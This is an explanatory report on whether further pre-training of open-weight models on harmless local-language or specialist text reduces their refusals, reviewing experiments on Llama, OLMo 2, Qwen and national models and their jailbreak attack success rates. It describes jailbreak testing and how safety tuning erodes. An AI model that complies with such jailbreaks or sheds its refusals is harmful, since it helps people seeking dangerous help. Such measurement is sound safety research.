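# Whether further training of open-weight models erodes their safety tuning, and what that means for hosting rules

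## What is continued pre-training, and what is safety tuning?

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba publish these models, often after training them to decline harmful requests, and other developers then train them further. A derivative model is one made by altering another model's weights. Some derivatives come from governments. A model that a country's own institutions build or adapt for its language and culture is usually called a "sovereign model".

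A national laboratory might download a model that already answers questions and declines to explain how to make a poison. The laboratory then trains it on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text in the national language, mostly news, textbooks and official reports, and puts the result on a domestic server for the public to use. The model may now refuse less, even though the text was harmless and nobody at the laboratory wanted fewer refusals. If it does, somebody has to be responsible for the change, and whoever runs the server may have to watch for misuse.

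In *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, Li and Lee (2024) of National Taiwan University took Llama-2-7b-chat, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta had already tuned for conversation, and continued its pre-training on one billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. Their language test shows why a laboratory would do this. When prompted in Chinese, the original model produced less than 1% of its output in Chinese and 99% in English. After the extra training, 83.5% was in Chinese.

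National programmes work on a larger scale. AI Singapore, a state-funded programme, trained two models on 200 billion tokens of Southeast Asian languages, English and code (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, *SEA-LION*, 2025). For a later version, it started from Alibaba's Qwen and trained it on another 100 billion tokens of regional text (TechNode, *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The developers of two other regional families, Sailor 2 and SeaLLM 3, used the same method (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, *OpenSeal*, 2026).

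### From base model to instruct model

A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which is not much use for conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of asking a base model for the capital of France. The model may well respond with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because a list of questions is a plausible continuation. An instruct model, which is a base model trained further to answer requests, replies that the capital is Paris.

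Developers usually turn a pre-trained model into an assistant in two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good answers. Developers write every pair in a fixed layout called a chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. They usually score the model only on the answer. Some pairs can combine a harmful request with a refusal, and from these the model learns that a refusal is likely to follow that sort of request.

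Preference training comes second. Human graders, or another model, compare two answers to the same request, preferring refusals to harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. In the classic version, the developer first trains a reward model to give each answer a score r, so that the probability of the chosen answer beating the rejected one is σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The logistic function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Lambert points out that supervised examples supply an answer to imitate token by token, while preference training works on whole answers and also marks some as answers to avoid.

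Safety tuning is whatever part of these two stages teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Refusals depend on the same weights as grammar and arithmetic, not on a separate filter in the downloaded file, so training that changes the weights for some other purpose can also change which requests the model refuses.

### The same loss on new text

Continued pre-training goes back to the first task, predicting raw text, and gives an existing model new text to predict. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, write the quantity that training minimises, the loss, in the standard form:

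L(θ) = −Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ), averaged over the training texts

The x's are the tokens of a text and θ is the model's weights. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The original pre-training and supervised fine-tuning use the same loss. Continued pre-training differs in its data, which consists of ordinary documents, usually without a chat template, in which every token counts towards the loss. Models learn the template after the original pre-training. In an experiment for *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of a small Qwen model produced gibberish when given prompts in chat format. A billion tokens of newspaper text therefore contain almost nothing that would reward or penalise a refusal. Any drop in refusals is a side effect, an instance of what researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

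Fine-tuning, by contrast, uses examples of requests and answers, and normally far fewer tokens. Huang and colleagues continued pre-training on 3.1 billion tokens, then fine-tuned on about 80,000 pairs of prompts and responses. Ng and colleagues used 200 billion tokens and 16.8 million pairs. The size of each training step need not differ much. Ng and colleagues continued pre-training at a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the same figure Lambert gives for fine-tuning the model OLMo 2.

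The two can be hard to tell apart. AI Singapore trained *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) on up to 150 billion tokens in what it calls continued pre-training, but used instruction data, worked reasoning, code and translation pairs instead of general web text. A change in refusals after such a run would be weak evidence of how training on newspapers and textbooks affects refusals.

Either kind of training can be full-parameter, which can change every weight, or use low-rank adapters (LoRA). LoRA freezes an original weight matrix and learns a correction to it as the product of two much thinner matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

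### Three routes to a derivative

A developer who wants a model in a local language can start from the instruct model or from the base model, and can restore the ability to converse in more than one way. The main routes are these:

- **Route (a): continue pre-training the instruct model itself.** Li and Lee did this, and so did Ng and colleagues with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Fine-tuning often follows.
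- **Route (b): continue pre-training the base model, then tune it anew.** Ng and colleagues began their second model this way, from Google's Gemma-2-9B.
- **Route (c): continue pre-training the base model, then add back the weight difference between the original instruct and base models.** Huang and colleagues, some of them at Taiwan's National Applied Research Laboratories, call this difference the chat vector.

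The arithmetic of route (c) is short. With τ for the chat vector,

τ = θ_instruct − θ_base, and θ_new = θ_continued + τ

The developer subtracts and adds the models' corresponding weights, with no further training. The models must share an architecture. *GIFT* (2026) describes how other researchers have since used such differences to transfer tuning between versions of a model, for example from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1.

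Strictly speaking, only route (a) can erode safety tuning, because it is the only route in which the model already has safety tuning when it is trained on the new text. A base model has had none. If a derivative built by route (b) explains how to make a poison, the likely reason is that the new developer's instruction data contained few or no refusals. In route (c), the refusals come from the original developer's tuning, and the risk is that the old weight difference works poorly when added to weights that have since changed.

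Huang and colleagues compared all three routes on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. They gave the models 200 Chinese safety prompts per category and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 judge the answers. The table shows the percentage of answers judged unsafe in the four categories where the models differed most.

| How the model was made | Insult | Unfairness | Crime | Privacy and property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
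| (a) Instruct model continued, then fine-tuned | 13.0 | 11.5 | 14.5 | 11.0 |
| (b) Base model continued, then fine-tuned | 66.0 | 24.0 | 37.5 | 15.5 |
| (c) Base model continued, chat vector added | 13.5 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| (c) The same, with fine-tuning before the chat vector | 7.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 6.0 |

The models for routes (a) and (b) were trained on the same Chinese text and given the same fine-tuning, so the gap between them comes mainly from the starting point. Much of Meta's safety tuning seems to have survived. This comparison can't show how much was lost because it has no row for the untouched Llama 2 chat model, and even with that row, the fine-tuning would make the loss hard to measure. Route (c) looks best here, but without fine-tuning, its model answered the safety prompts in Chinese only 62.6% of the time.

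Ng and colleagues did find that continued pre-training on route (a) "eroded" a different skill, following instructions in English. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 77.03 on IFEval, a test of this skill. After continued pre-training, a first round of fine-tuning raised the score by 3.86 points to 62.89, which implies a score of about 59 before that round. Models learn both to follow instructions and to refuse during the tuning stages, so the result gives some reason to worry about refusals, but it does not measure them.

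Published models often mix the routes. Ng and colleagues later merged the weights of the original Llama instruct model back into one of their derivatives, and Google's tuned Gemma into the other. Even a developer's own documents can leave the route unclear. AI Singapore describes the starting point of the larger SEA-LION-v4.8 model in one place as the release that NVIDIA had already tuned, and in another as a base model.

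A developer's warning doesn't settle what a derivative will refuse. AI Singapore made *Qwen SEA LION v4 8B VL* from one of Alibaba's instruct models, and warns on its page that it "has not been aligned for safety" and that users should do their own safety tuning. The same warning appears on the page for AI Singapore's *sea-lion-7b*, where it simply describes a base model. On the derivative of an instruct model, it probably means that AI Singapore added no safety tuning of its own, so some of the parent's refusals may remain. Another arm of the Singapore government has worked on safety tuning for an earlier SEA-LION model. *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised and preference training as ways to make that model less toxic in Singlish, the local form of English.

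### Refusals, attacks and toxicity

Researchers measure safety in several ways that are easy to confuse. The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, often disguised, that the model fulfils. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests.

Suppose that testers send a model 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that merely sound risky, such as how to kill a stuck computer process. After training on local text, the model's refusal rate, the share of harmful requests it declines, falls from 95% to 80%, which is worse. Its over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests it declines, also falls, from 10% to 4%, which is an improvement. Of the 20 harmful requests that the retrained model does not decline, 12 get a usable answer and 8 get rambling, so the attack success rate is 12%, not 20%. If the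 testers then wrap the same 100 harmful requests in a role-play and the model fulfils 35 of them, the attack success rate on disguised requests is 35%, even though the refusal rate on plain ones is still 80%.

Continued pre-training can make a model ramble. In Li and Lee's experiment, it raised the share of repeated four-token sequences under Chinese prompts from about 10% to 55%. A model that repeats itself this much may stop refusing harmful requests without becoming much help to a poisoner.

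A toxicity score is another measure, produced by a classifier that rates how insulting, hateful or threatening a text is. Huang and colleagues used Google's Perspective API, which gives scores from 0 to 1, and counted an output as toxic at 0.5 or above. A polite and accurate recipe for a poison would probably score close to 0, while a crude insult would score high even if nobody had asked for anything dangerous. Li and Lee also measured toxicity rather than refusals, so their results are only indirect evidence on the question about the national laboratory. AI Singapore's benchmark also tests whether a model can recognise unsafe prompts and responses, but a model could do that well and still comply with unsafe prompts.

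### Two kinds of host

The laboratory's model can reach the public through two kinds of service. One is a repository host, which stores the weights for download. Hugging Face, the best-known example, offers the Qwen-based SEA-LION model for free, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM*. A repository host can inspect the files, the description and the uploader's account, and it can count downloads, but it cannot see what anyone later asks the model.

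An inference host runs the model on its own machines and sends back the answers. NVIDIA has done this with an earlier SEA-LION model, under its own terms of use. Because an inference host can see each request and answer, and usually which customer sent the request, it can screen for misuse in ways that a repository host cannot.

The laboratory in the opening case becomes an inference host as soon as it opens its server to the public. If it also uploads the weights to a repository, anyone can copy them and run the model on a private machine, where neither the laboratory nor the repository's operator sees the requests.

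## Does continued pre-training on harmless text reduce refusals?

Continued pre-training on harmless text probably does reduce refusals, but only partly. In the one experiment that comes close to counting refusals, researchers trained instruct models further on ordinary text in a new language, and the models lost an average of five to eight points out of 100 on a set of safety tests. The same models lost far more of their ability to follow instructions. The other controlled experiments measured toxicity, which is different from refusal and sometimes moves the other way.

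"Controlled" here means that the researchers tested an instruct model, continued its pre-training on harmless text, and tested it again before doing anything else to it. The timing of the second test matters because fine-tuning often follows, and *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) shows that fine-tuning can itself raise the attack success rate of Llama 2 and Mistral models, even when its examples are harmless.

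### Toxicity after training on Chinese

In an early experiment, Li and Lee continued pre-training Llama 2 on Traditional Chinese text and tested for toxic outputs rather than refusals. They gave the original and retrained models prompts from ToxiGen, a hate-speech dataset, in English and in Chinese translation, and used a classifier to count the toxic outputs. The toxic share barely changed on English prompts, from 0.03% to 0.05%, but rose from 0.22% to 5.74% on Chinese prompts.

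The original model almost always answered Chinese prompts in English, so the 0.22% was measured mostly on English answers, while the 5.74% was measured mostly on Chinese ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the Chinese text removed the model's safety tuning in Chinese. Llama 2 may always have been more toxic in Chinese but given too few Chinese answers to show it. A better baseline would have been the original model instructed to reply in Chinese.

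Li and Lee's attempts at a remedy fit this reading. They repeated the training several times. In some runs they froze part of the network, meaning that they left those weights unchanged. In others they trained only a small adapter such as LoRA. The table shows most of these runs in order of how often the model answered Chinese prompts in Chinese. (Attention modules let each token draw on earlier tokens, and feed-forward modules then process each token separately.)

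| What Li and Lee trained | Answers in Chinese to Chinese prompts | Toxic outputs on Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original model) | 0.95% | 0.22% |
| LoRA, learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 28.85% | 0.79% |
| Everything except the attention modules | 58.5% | 3.15% |
| Everything except the feed-forward modules | 63.8% | 3.31% |
| Everything except the last ten layers | 76.25% | 4.69% |
| Everything | 83.5% | 5.74% |
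| Everything except the first ten layers | 89.2% | 7.12% |
| LoRA, learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 90.85% | 7.97% |

Toxicity rises almost in step with the share of answers in Chinese. At the learning rate in the second row, the LoRA model still answered most Chinese prompts in English, which may be why LoRA appears to limit toxicity there. The learning rate sets the size of each training step. When Li and Lee made it ten times larger, LoRA produced the most Chinese and the most toxicity, more than full training did. So training few weights does not by itself make LoRA protective. (IA)³, an even smaller adapter that only rescales some of the model's internal signals, kept toxicity at 0.17% or below, but the model still answered Chinese prompts in English at least 95% of the time.

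The language of the answers probably isn't the whole explanation. If every toxic output was in Chinese, then about 2.7% of the Chinese answers were toxic in the slower LoRA run, 6.9% after full training and 8.8% in the faster LoRA run (the toxic share divided by the Chinese share). On that assumption, the Chinese answers were toxic more often when the training changed the model more. These rates are rough because Li and Lee measured the language of the answers on sentences from TED talks, not on the ToxiGen prompts. Their classifier was also the default for an English dataset and may be inaccurate on Chinese text.

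### Wrapping new text in the chat template

In *InstructionCP*, Chen and Lee (2024) tried to prevent the loss in the eight-billion-parameter instruct version of Llama 3 by changing the format of the new text. They guessed that a model would forget less if the new text came inside the chat template, like the conversations it had been trained on.

They therefore presented each text as though the assistant had written it. Each training example had the markers for a user's turn with nothing between them, followed by the Chinese text between the markers that open and close the assistant's turn. The loss was still the ordinary next-token loss. In effect, the model learned to answer an empty question with Chinese text.

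Chen and Lee trained the model on 0.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, once with the template and once without, making ten passes over the text each time. On Chinese ToxiGen prompts, the original model had a toxicity score of 0.14. Training raised it to 0.26 without the template, but only to 0.16 with it. On English prompts, the scores were 0.10 originally, 0.12 without the template and 0.07 with it.

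Chen and Lee don't give a unit for these scores. If they are percentages, like Li and Lee's, they are all tiny. If they are fractions, toxic outputs on Chinese prompts rose from 14% to 26%, which would be serious. Either way, toxicity less than doubled, compared with the 26-fold rise in the Llama 2 experiment.

The template result also shows that a model can learn to answer in Chinese without becoming much more toxic, at least if it starts as Llama 3 and is trained on this kind of text. After training with the template, the model answered Chinese prompts in Chinese 99% of the time. After training without it, the model did so only 49% of the time, yet its answers were more toxic.

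The effect on conversation was larger. MT-Bench is a set of multi-turn questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10. In English, the original model scored 7.8. The score fell to 4.3 after training without the template, but only to 7.6 with it. The model trained without the template often drifted off topic and seemed to lose the ability to end a conversation, probably because its training text never contained the marker that ends a turn. In Chinese, the original model scored 4.1, against 4.6 without the template and 6.7 with it. For the Chinese test, Chen and Lee told GPT-4 to give zero to any answer in the wrong language, which lowered the original model's score. In a smaller Japanese experiment, the original model scored 4.9, against 4.8 without the template and 6.6 with it.

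Chen and Lee conclude that the template preserves the model's defences against toxic inputs, but they didn't test refusals of dangerous requests. Their training text also differed from newspapers and textbooks. It was instruction data, split so that each question and each answer became a separate text. They found that the method needs instruction data with low perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text (the exponential of its average loss). The instruction data that worked had a perplexity of 15 or less, while the Wikipedia text they tried was at 30 or more. They concede that suitable data may be scarce in some languages. A laboratory with a billion tokens of official reports in its national language therefore can't rely on this method.

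### Five languages and a test of refusals

The best evidence on refusals comes from a later experiment by Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025), reported in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*. They used the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 Instruct, an open model with fully documented training data. They trained each version separately on 200 million tokens of web text in Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo, without the chat template. Full training produced ten models, one for each combination of size and language. They tested these models in English on a safety suite that is scored from 0 to 1 and mostly measures refusals.

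The smaller model's average safety score fell from 0.851 to 0.797, a drop of 6%, and the larger model's fell from 0.821 to 0.737, a drop of 10%. For someone worried about misuse, the shortfall from a perfect score is a more natural measure, because it is roughly the share of safety tests that the model fails. The shortfall grew from 0.149 to 0.203 in the smaller model, an increase of about 36%, and from 0.179 to 0.263 in the larger one, an increase of about 47%.

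Instruction-following declined much more. On IFEval, the smaller model's score fell by about a third, from 0.675 to 0.456, and the larger model's fell by about two fifths, from 0.763 to 0.448.

All ten models scored lower on safety than the originals, which is hard to attribute to chance, but the size of the drop varied considerably. The larger model's score fell only to 0.792 after training on Amharic but to 0.657 after Hausa, a shortfall nearly twice as large. In the smaller model, Nepali did the most damage to safety and the least to instruction-following, while Igbo did the opposite. The larger models don't show this pattern, which weakens one possible explanation, that a badly damaged model gives answers too garbled to count as compliance. The paper doesn't explain the differences between languages.

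The prompts were in English, so a model trained on Hausa web pages had become less safe in English, whereas Li and Lee had found almost no change in English toxicity. The two results are compatible, because a model can refuse less without becoming more toxic. Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't test safety in the new languages.

### What the safety score counts

The score comes from a suite that the developers of Tülu 3, a family of open instruct models, assembled for their own testing. It is the average of six benchmarks, each weighted equally regardless of its number of prompts (*Tulu 3*, 2024). A separate model, WildGuard, judges whether an answer is a refusal.

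- HarmBench has 321 harmful requests.
- Do-Anything-Now has 300 harmful requests inside jailbreaks, which are disguises meant to get around safety tuning.
- JailbreakTrigger has 400 prompts based on 13 kinds of jailbreak.
- WildGuardTest has 1,725 items, of which 45% are adversarial.
- WildJailbreakTest has 2,000 disguised harmful requests and 210 harmless ones in a similar style.
- XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that merely resemble them.

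So the score mixes refusals with over-refusal. The safe prompts in XSTest account for about 9% of the total. Those in WildJailbreakTest add 2% if the testers pooled all its prompts, or 8% if they averaged the scores for harmful and harmless prompts. WildGuardTest may add more. *Olmo 3* (2025), which uses several of the same benchmarks, describes it as also covering suitable responses to harmless prompts.

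This mixture could hide part of the loss. A model that refuses less of everything does worse on harmful prompts and better on harmless ones. Suppose harmless prompts carry 15% of the weight. If the smaller OLMo model improved on them by 5 points out of 100, its overall drop of 5.4 points would mean a drop of about 7.2 points on harmful prompts. If it got 10 points worse on harmless prompts instead, the drop on harmful ones would be about 4.6 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues report only one average for each model and language, so their results don't show how much the scores on harmful prompts changed.

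The score also averages plain requests with disguised ones, and results on the two can differ widely. In *Tulu 3*, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 82.8 out of 100 on HarmBench but 45.0 on Do-Anything-Now, a jailbreak test. The average could therefore drop because the model resists jailbreaks less well, even if it handles a direct request for a poison much as before. That would still matter to a host, but it differs from the problem in the opening case, where ordinary users may find that the model refuses less.

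### Freezing half of the columns

Yamaguchi and colleagues also tested a remedy they call Source-Shielded Updates. Before the new training begins, it freezes the weights that matter most to the model's existing abilities.

To find those weights, the researchers ran 500 examples from OLMo 2's original instruction data through the model. For each weight θᵢⱼ, which connects input j to output i in a layer, they calculated an importance score:

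sᵢⱼ = |θᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖₂

Here ‖Xⱼ‖₂ measures how strongly input j was active over the 500 examples. A weight scores highly if both it and this value are large. Each column of the weight matrix holds all the weights attached to one input. The researchers added up the scores in each column and froze the half of the columns with the highest totals. Training still changed the remaining columns and the parts of the model that convert tokens into numbers and back.

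Suppose one column has weights 0.5 and −0.5 and an input activity of 10, while another has weights 2 and 1 and an input activity of 1. The first column scores 10 and the second scores 3, so the method freezes the first. Its weights are smaller, but its higher input activity gives it the higher score.

The table shows averages over the five languages. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA that gives more trainable parameters to more important weight matrices. The last column is a standard score for translation from English into the new language, where higher is better.

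| Training method | Safety, 7B | Safety, 13B | IFEval, 7B | IFEval, 13B | Translation, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.851 | 0.821 | 0.675 | 0.763 | 20.1 |
| Full training | 0.797 | 0.737 | 0.456 | 0.448 | 30.7 |
| AdaLoRA | 0.824 | 0.799 | 0.669 | 0.719 | 19.9 |
| Random half of columns frozen | 0.835 | 0.783 | 0.608 | 0.630 | 30.2 |
| Most important half frozen | 0.850 | 0.805 | 0.669 | 0.730 | 31.0 |

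Freezing the important columns prevented nearly all of the safety loss in the smaller model and about four fifths of it in the larger one. The smaller model still learned the new languages as well as it did under full training. AdaLoRA also partly protected safety, but the model trained with it scored no better on translation than the original. Similarly, Li and Lee's slower LoRA run stayed less toxic but learned little Chinese.

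Freezing columns at random prevented about 70% of the safety loss in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from changing fewer weights, regardless of which ones. The importance score makes a bigger difference to instruction-following.

A laboratory could use this method without the original developer's data. When Yamaguchi and colleagues replaced the OLMo 2 examples with Alpaca, a public set of instructions, the smaller model's safety score after training on Igbo was 0.849, against 0.851 with the original data. But Igbo was an easy test, because even full training on it had lowered that model's score only to 0.816. The researchers also found that freezing more than half of the columns generally protects the model's English abilities better, but the model learns less of the new language.

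### Newer models and specialist text

One set of results seems to show safety improving. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, an earlier study by Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024), continued the pre-training of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in seven languages, including Amharic, Bengali and Burmese, with 500 million tokens each. It trained only the top two layers, the bottom two, and the parts that convert tokens into numbers and back. Its safety score estimates how likely a model is to produce a benign sentence rather than a hateful one in the new language. On ToxiGen, the average score rose from about 0.09 to 0.14 for both models, while the IFEval score fell from 0.70 to 0.37 for Qwen2.5 and from 0.73 to 0.30 for Llama 3.1.

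The score probably depends heavily on how well the model handles the language, and it would be a mistake to read this result as better safety tuning. The test doesn't ask the model to answer a request, so the model has nothing to refuse. The original models, with all their safety tuning, scored only about 0.1, which, taken at face value, would mean that they strongly preferred the hateful sentences. Merging the original model's weights back into a retrained one also tended to lower the score, although it improved instruction-following. If the test measured the effects of safety tuning, restoring some of the original model should not have lowered the score.

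The same study had somewhat more hopeful results for a newer model, Qwen3 14B, which the researchers also retrained in three languages. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to English instructions with those of GPT-4, the original won 30.7% of the time. Its win rate fell to 27.1% after training on Telugu, 24.2% after Bengali and 10.1% after Amharic. Alibaba lists Telugu and Bengali among the languages that Qwen3 supports, but not Amharic. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 34.4% to below 3% in all three languages. A model that already knows a language may have less to learn from the new text and so forget less. The study didn't test refusals, so whether they follow the same pattern is a guess. Size alone doesn't seem to help, since the larger OLMo 2 model lost more safety than the smaller one.

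Specialist text may be harmless in purpose but still full of dangerous detail. Yu, Chiang and colleagues at the security company TrendMicro (*Primus*, 2025) continued the pre-training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on cybersecurity text, including records of software vulnerabilities, malware and groups of attackers, and about 2.6 billion tokens of filtered web pages. They report no significant difference from the original Llama in tests with Garak, a tool that probes language models for weaknesses.

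The apparent lack of loss comes from tests of a later version of the model. To produce that version, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on fewer than a thousand examples to restore its ability to follow instructions, then merged it with the original Llama. The merge could have brought back any refusals that training on the security text had removed. The result is encouraging for developers who follow all of these steps, but it is weak evidence about continued pre-training alone.

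### How much safety tuning survives

None of these experiments came close to removing all of a model's safety tuning. The base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety tuning, gave toxic outputs on 24.8% of Li and Lee's Chinese prompts. The retrained chat model did so on 5.74%, which is still much closer to the original chat model's rate than to the base model's. In English, it lost almost none of its safety tuning.

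The OLMo 2 models also kept most of their safety. After full training, the smaller one still scored 0.797. *Tulu 3* reports scores on the same suite of 0.752 for the original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 0.562 for Mistral's Ministral 8B Instruct. A laboratory's choice of starting model can therefore affect safety more than the damage from its own training.

The evidence best supports partial erosion of safety tuning, in English as well as the new language, because the OLMo 2 models became less safe in English. How far this extends to other models is much less clear. The evidence on refusals comes from one research group, two models of the same family and a mixed score on English prompts. The toxicity experiments give another reason to worry about the new language, but they don't measure how many dangerous requests a model would fulfil.

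Yamaguchi and colleagues trained each OLMo 2 model on 200 million tokens, a thousandth of the 200 billion that AI Singapore used for two of its models. None of these experiments varied the amount of text, so they don't show whether the loss levels off or keeps growing. National programmes may also mix English and code into their training text, as AI Singapore did, which could reduce the forgetting. The five-to-eight-point loss is therefore a poor forecast for a national model, which could lose more or less.

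## Do published models adapted to a language or profession refuse less?

Some published derivatives refuse less than the instruct model from the same family, but it is much harder to show that retraining eroded their safety tuning. The derivative below with the highest attack success rate, a Nordic model, started from a base model, which had no safety tuning to lose. At least two of the small derivatives that scored lower than their family's instruct model probably also started from a base model.

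### Jailbreaks against national models

In October 2025, Chae, Kim and colleagues at Seoul National University published *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, which compares ten models from six countries, mostly on their knowledge of local culture. They also tried to jailbreak most of the models, using ten harmful requests, two each on crime, abuse, hate speech, self-harm and sensitive history. They put each request into 75 jailbreak templates from GPTFuzzer, a tool for generating attacks, which gave 750 outputs per model. An appendix gives the results for the ten requests without templates.

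The table shows the six smaller models, all with seven or eight billion parameters.

| Model | Relation to Llama 3 | Harmful outputs, plain requests | Attack success rate with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Meta's own instruct model | 0 of 10 | 15.6% |
| Typhoon 1.5X (Thai) | Derivative | 1 of 10 | 34.0% |
| Llama 3 8B from AI Sweden (Nordic) | Derivative | 5 of 10 | 70.8% |
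| Qwen2 7B (Alibaba) | None | 0 of 10 | 32.3% |
| Exaone 3 7.8B (LG) | None | 1 of 10 | 36.5% |
| Ministral 8B (Mistral) | None | 2 of 10 | 73.6% |

Chae and colleagues describe the two derivatives' rates as roughly two to three times that of Llama 3 8B, but by their own counts the Thai model's rate was 2.2 times as high and the Nordic model's 4.5 times. The plain requests matter more for ordinary users, who don't write jailbreaks. The Nordic model fulfilled half of these requests, while the Thai model fulfilled one, which could easily be chance.

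Ministral did worst under attack, although it isn't derived from another company's model. The Thai model did about as well as Qwen2 and Exaone. Llama 3 was unusually resistant for its size, so almost any model would have looked weak in comparison.

The test was also small. The 750 outputs come from only ten requests, so a model that handles one topic badly can fail dozens of times for the same reason. A fifth of the outputs answer two requests for arguments defending colonialism and slavery, which a model might write as a debating exercise. Chae and colleagues used a single attack tool and concede that other attacks could change the ranking. They ran their main experiments before December 2024, on models released that year, so the figures are a poor guide to adapted versions of current models.

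Some of the Nordic model's harmful outputs may have been of little use. Three Americans rated its answers to ordinary questions in English 2.9 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 4.1 for Llama 3 8B.

### Base or instruct?

The developers' own descriptions show that neither built its model by further training Meta's instruct model. The higher rates are therefore not erosion of that model's safety tuning, though Chae and colleagues treat them as a side effect of adapting Llama 3 to a local language.

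The Nordic model took route (b). According to *AI-Sweden-Models/Llama-3-8B* (2024), AI Sweden, the Swedish national AI centre, continued the pre-training of Meta's base model on 227 billion tokens of Swedish, Norwegian and Danish, changing all of the weights. It then made an instruct model by training the result for 12 hours on instruction data from a partner, 42labs. The lineage listed with *Llama-3-8B-instruct-q8-gguf*, AI Sweden's compressed copy of the instruct model, confirms this order. AI Sweden's *Models & Resources* tells organisations that use its models to add any guardrails they need.

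The Nordic model never had Meta's safety tuning. Its 70.8% probably reflects how few refusals it learned in those 12 hours. To test whether the Nordic text itself did any harm, someone would have to give Meta's original base model the same 12 hours of instruction training and run the same attacks on it.

In *Llama-3-Typhoon-1.5X-8B-instruct*, Pipatanakul, Manakul and colleagues (2024) describe the Thai model as a merge of their earlier Typhoon 1.5 with Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct. They took more of the upper layers from Typhoon because they had found that those layers matter most for accurate answers in Thai. The pretrained version of Typhoon 1.5 had little or no safety tuning; SCB10X's *llama 3 typhoon v1.5 8b* describes it as a base model without "any moderation mechanisms".

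The merge therefore put some of Meta's tuning into a model that had probably never had it. That could explain why the Thai model resisted attacks much better than the Nordic one, although their instruction data also differed. Pipatanakul and colleagues tested the merged model on exams, conversation and instruction-following in Thai and English, but report no safety test.

One Norwegian derivative, NB-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, did start from Meta's instruct model. Its *Model Card* also describes preference training on Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" data. Comparing this model with its parent would test for erosion more fairly than the Nordic comparison, though it would measure the effect of all the further training, not of the Norwegian text alone.

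### Refusals that never reached the new language

Retraining may also not be the cause of a derivative's poor results in a local language. The original developer may have done nearly all of its safety tuning in English, so the refusals may never have worked well in the other language.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for this in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They translated a public set of harmful requests, and native speakers corrected the translations and then rewrote them to sound local. The team ran these prompts through seven- or eight-billion-parameter versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 and recorded the hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes at each layer.

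In English, harmful and harmless prompts produce clearly different hidden states. The difference between the two averages is what Oppong and colleagues call the English refusal direction, r_en. They calculated the same difference for each African language, r_lang, and asked how much of the English direction it contained:

retained share = (r_en · r_lang) / (r_en · r_en) × 100

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, r_en was (4, 0) and r_lang was (0.4, 3). The retained share would be 1.6 / 16, or 10%. The model would still distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in the second language, but mostly along a different direction than in English.

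At the layer they report in detail, the share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in six of those. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at 27%. Native speakers who read the models' answers also found that Llama refused somewhat better in Swahili than in the other three languages. Mistral gave at least one fluent Swahili answer that complied with a harmful request, so poor Swahili can't be the only reason for its failures.

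These measurements are indirect, because the direction separates two kinds of prompt and a model can recognise a harmful prompt without refusing it. Oppong and colleagues also estimated the probability that the models would begin with a standard refusal, which averaged about 1%. That figure leaves out refusals worded differently and is hard to interpret without the same figure for English prompts. The two measures also don't agree well. Hausa had some of the weakest retained shares but the highest probability of refusal, at nearly 4%. The models also split Amharic words into many fragments and sometimes produced corrupted text, which may distort both measures.

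Even so, the evidence is good enough that testers should compare a national model with its parent in the same language. Suppose that a parent model refuses 95% of harmful requests in English and 20% in Hausa, and that its Hausa derivative refuses 90% and 20%. Someone who compared the parent in English with the derivative in Hausa would report a fall of 75 points, although the training lowered refusals by five points in English and not at all in Hausa. The derivative could still be more dangerous in Hausa than its parent, because it would write better Hausa when it complied.

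This problem probably doesn't explain the Nordic result, since Chae and colleagues list their ten requests in English. It could explain a bad result in a test that used Thai or Norwegian prompts.

Oppong and colleagues also looked at AfriqueQwen, a version of Qwen for African languages, and found that it often complied with harmful requests in English. Further training may have eroded the model's safety tuning, or its developers may have started from a base model and added few refusals.

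### Small derivatives on Hugging Face

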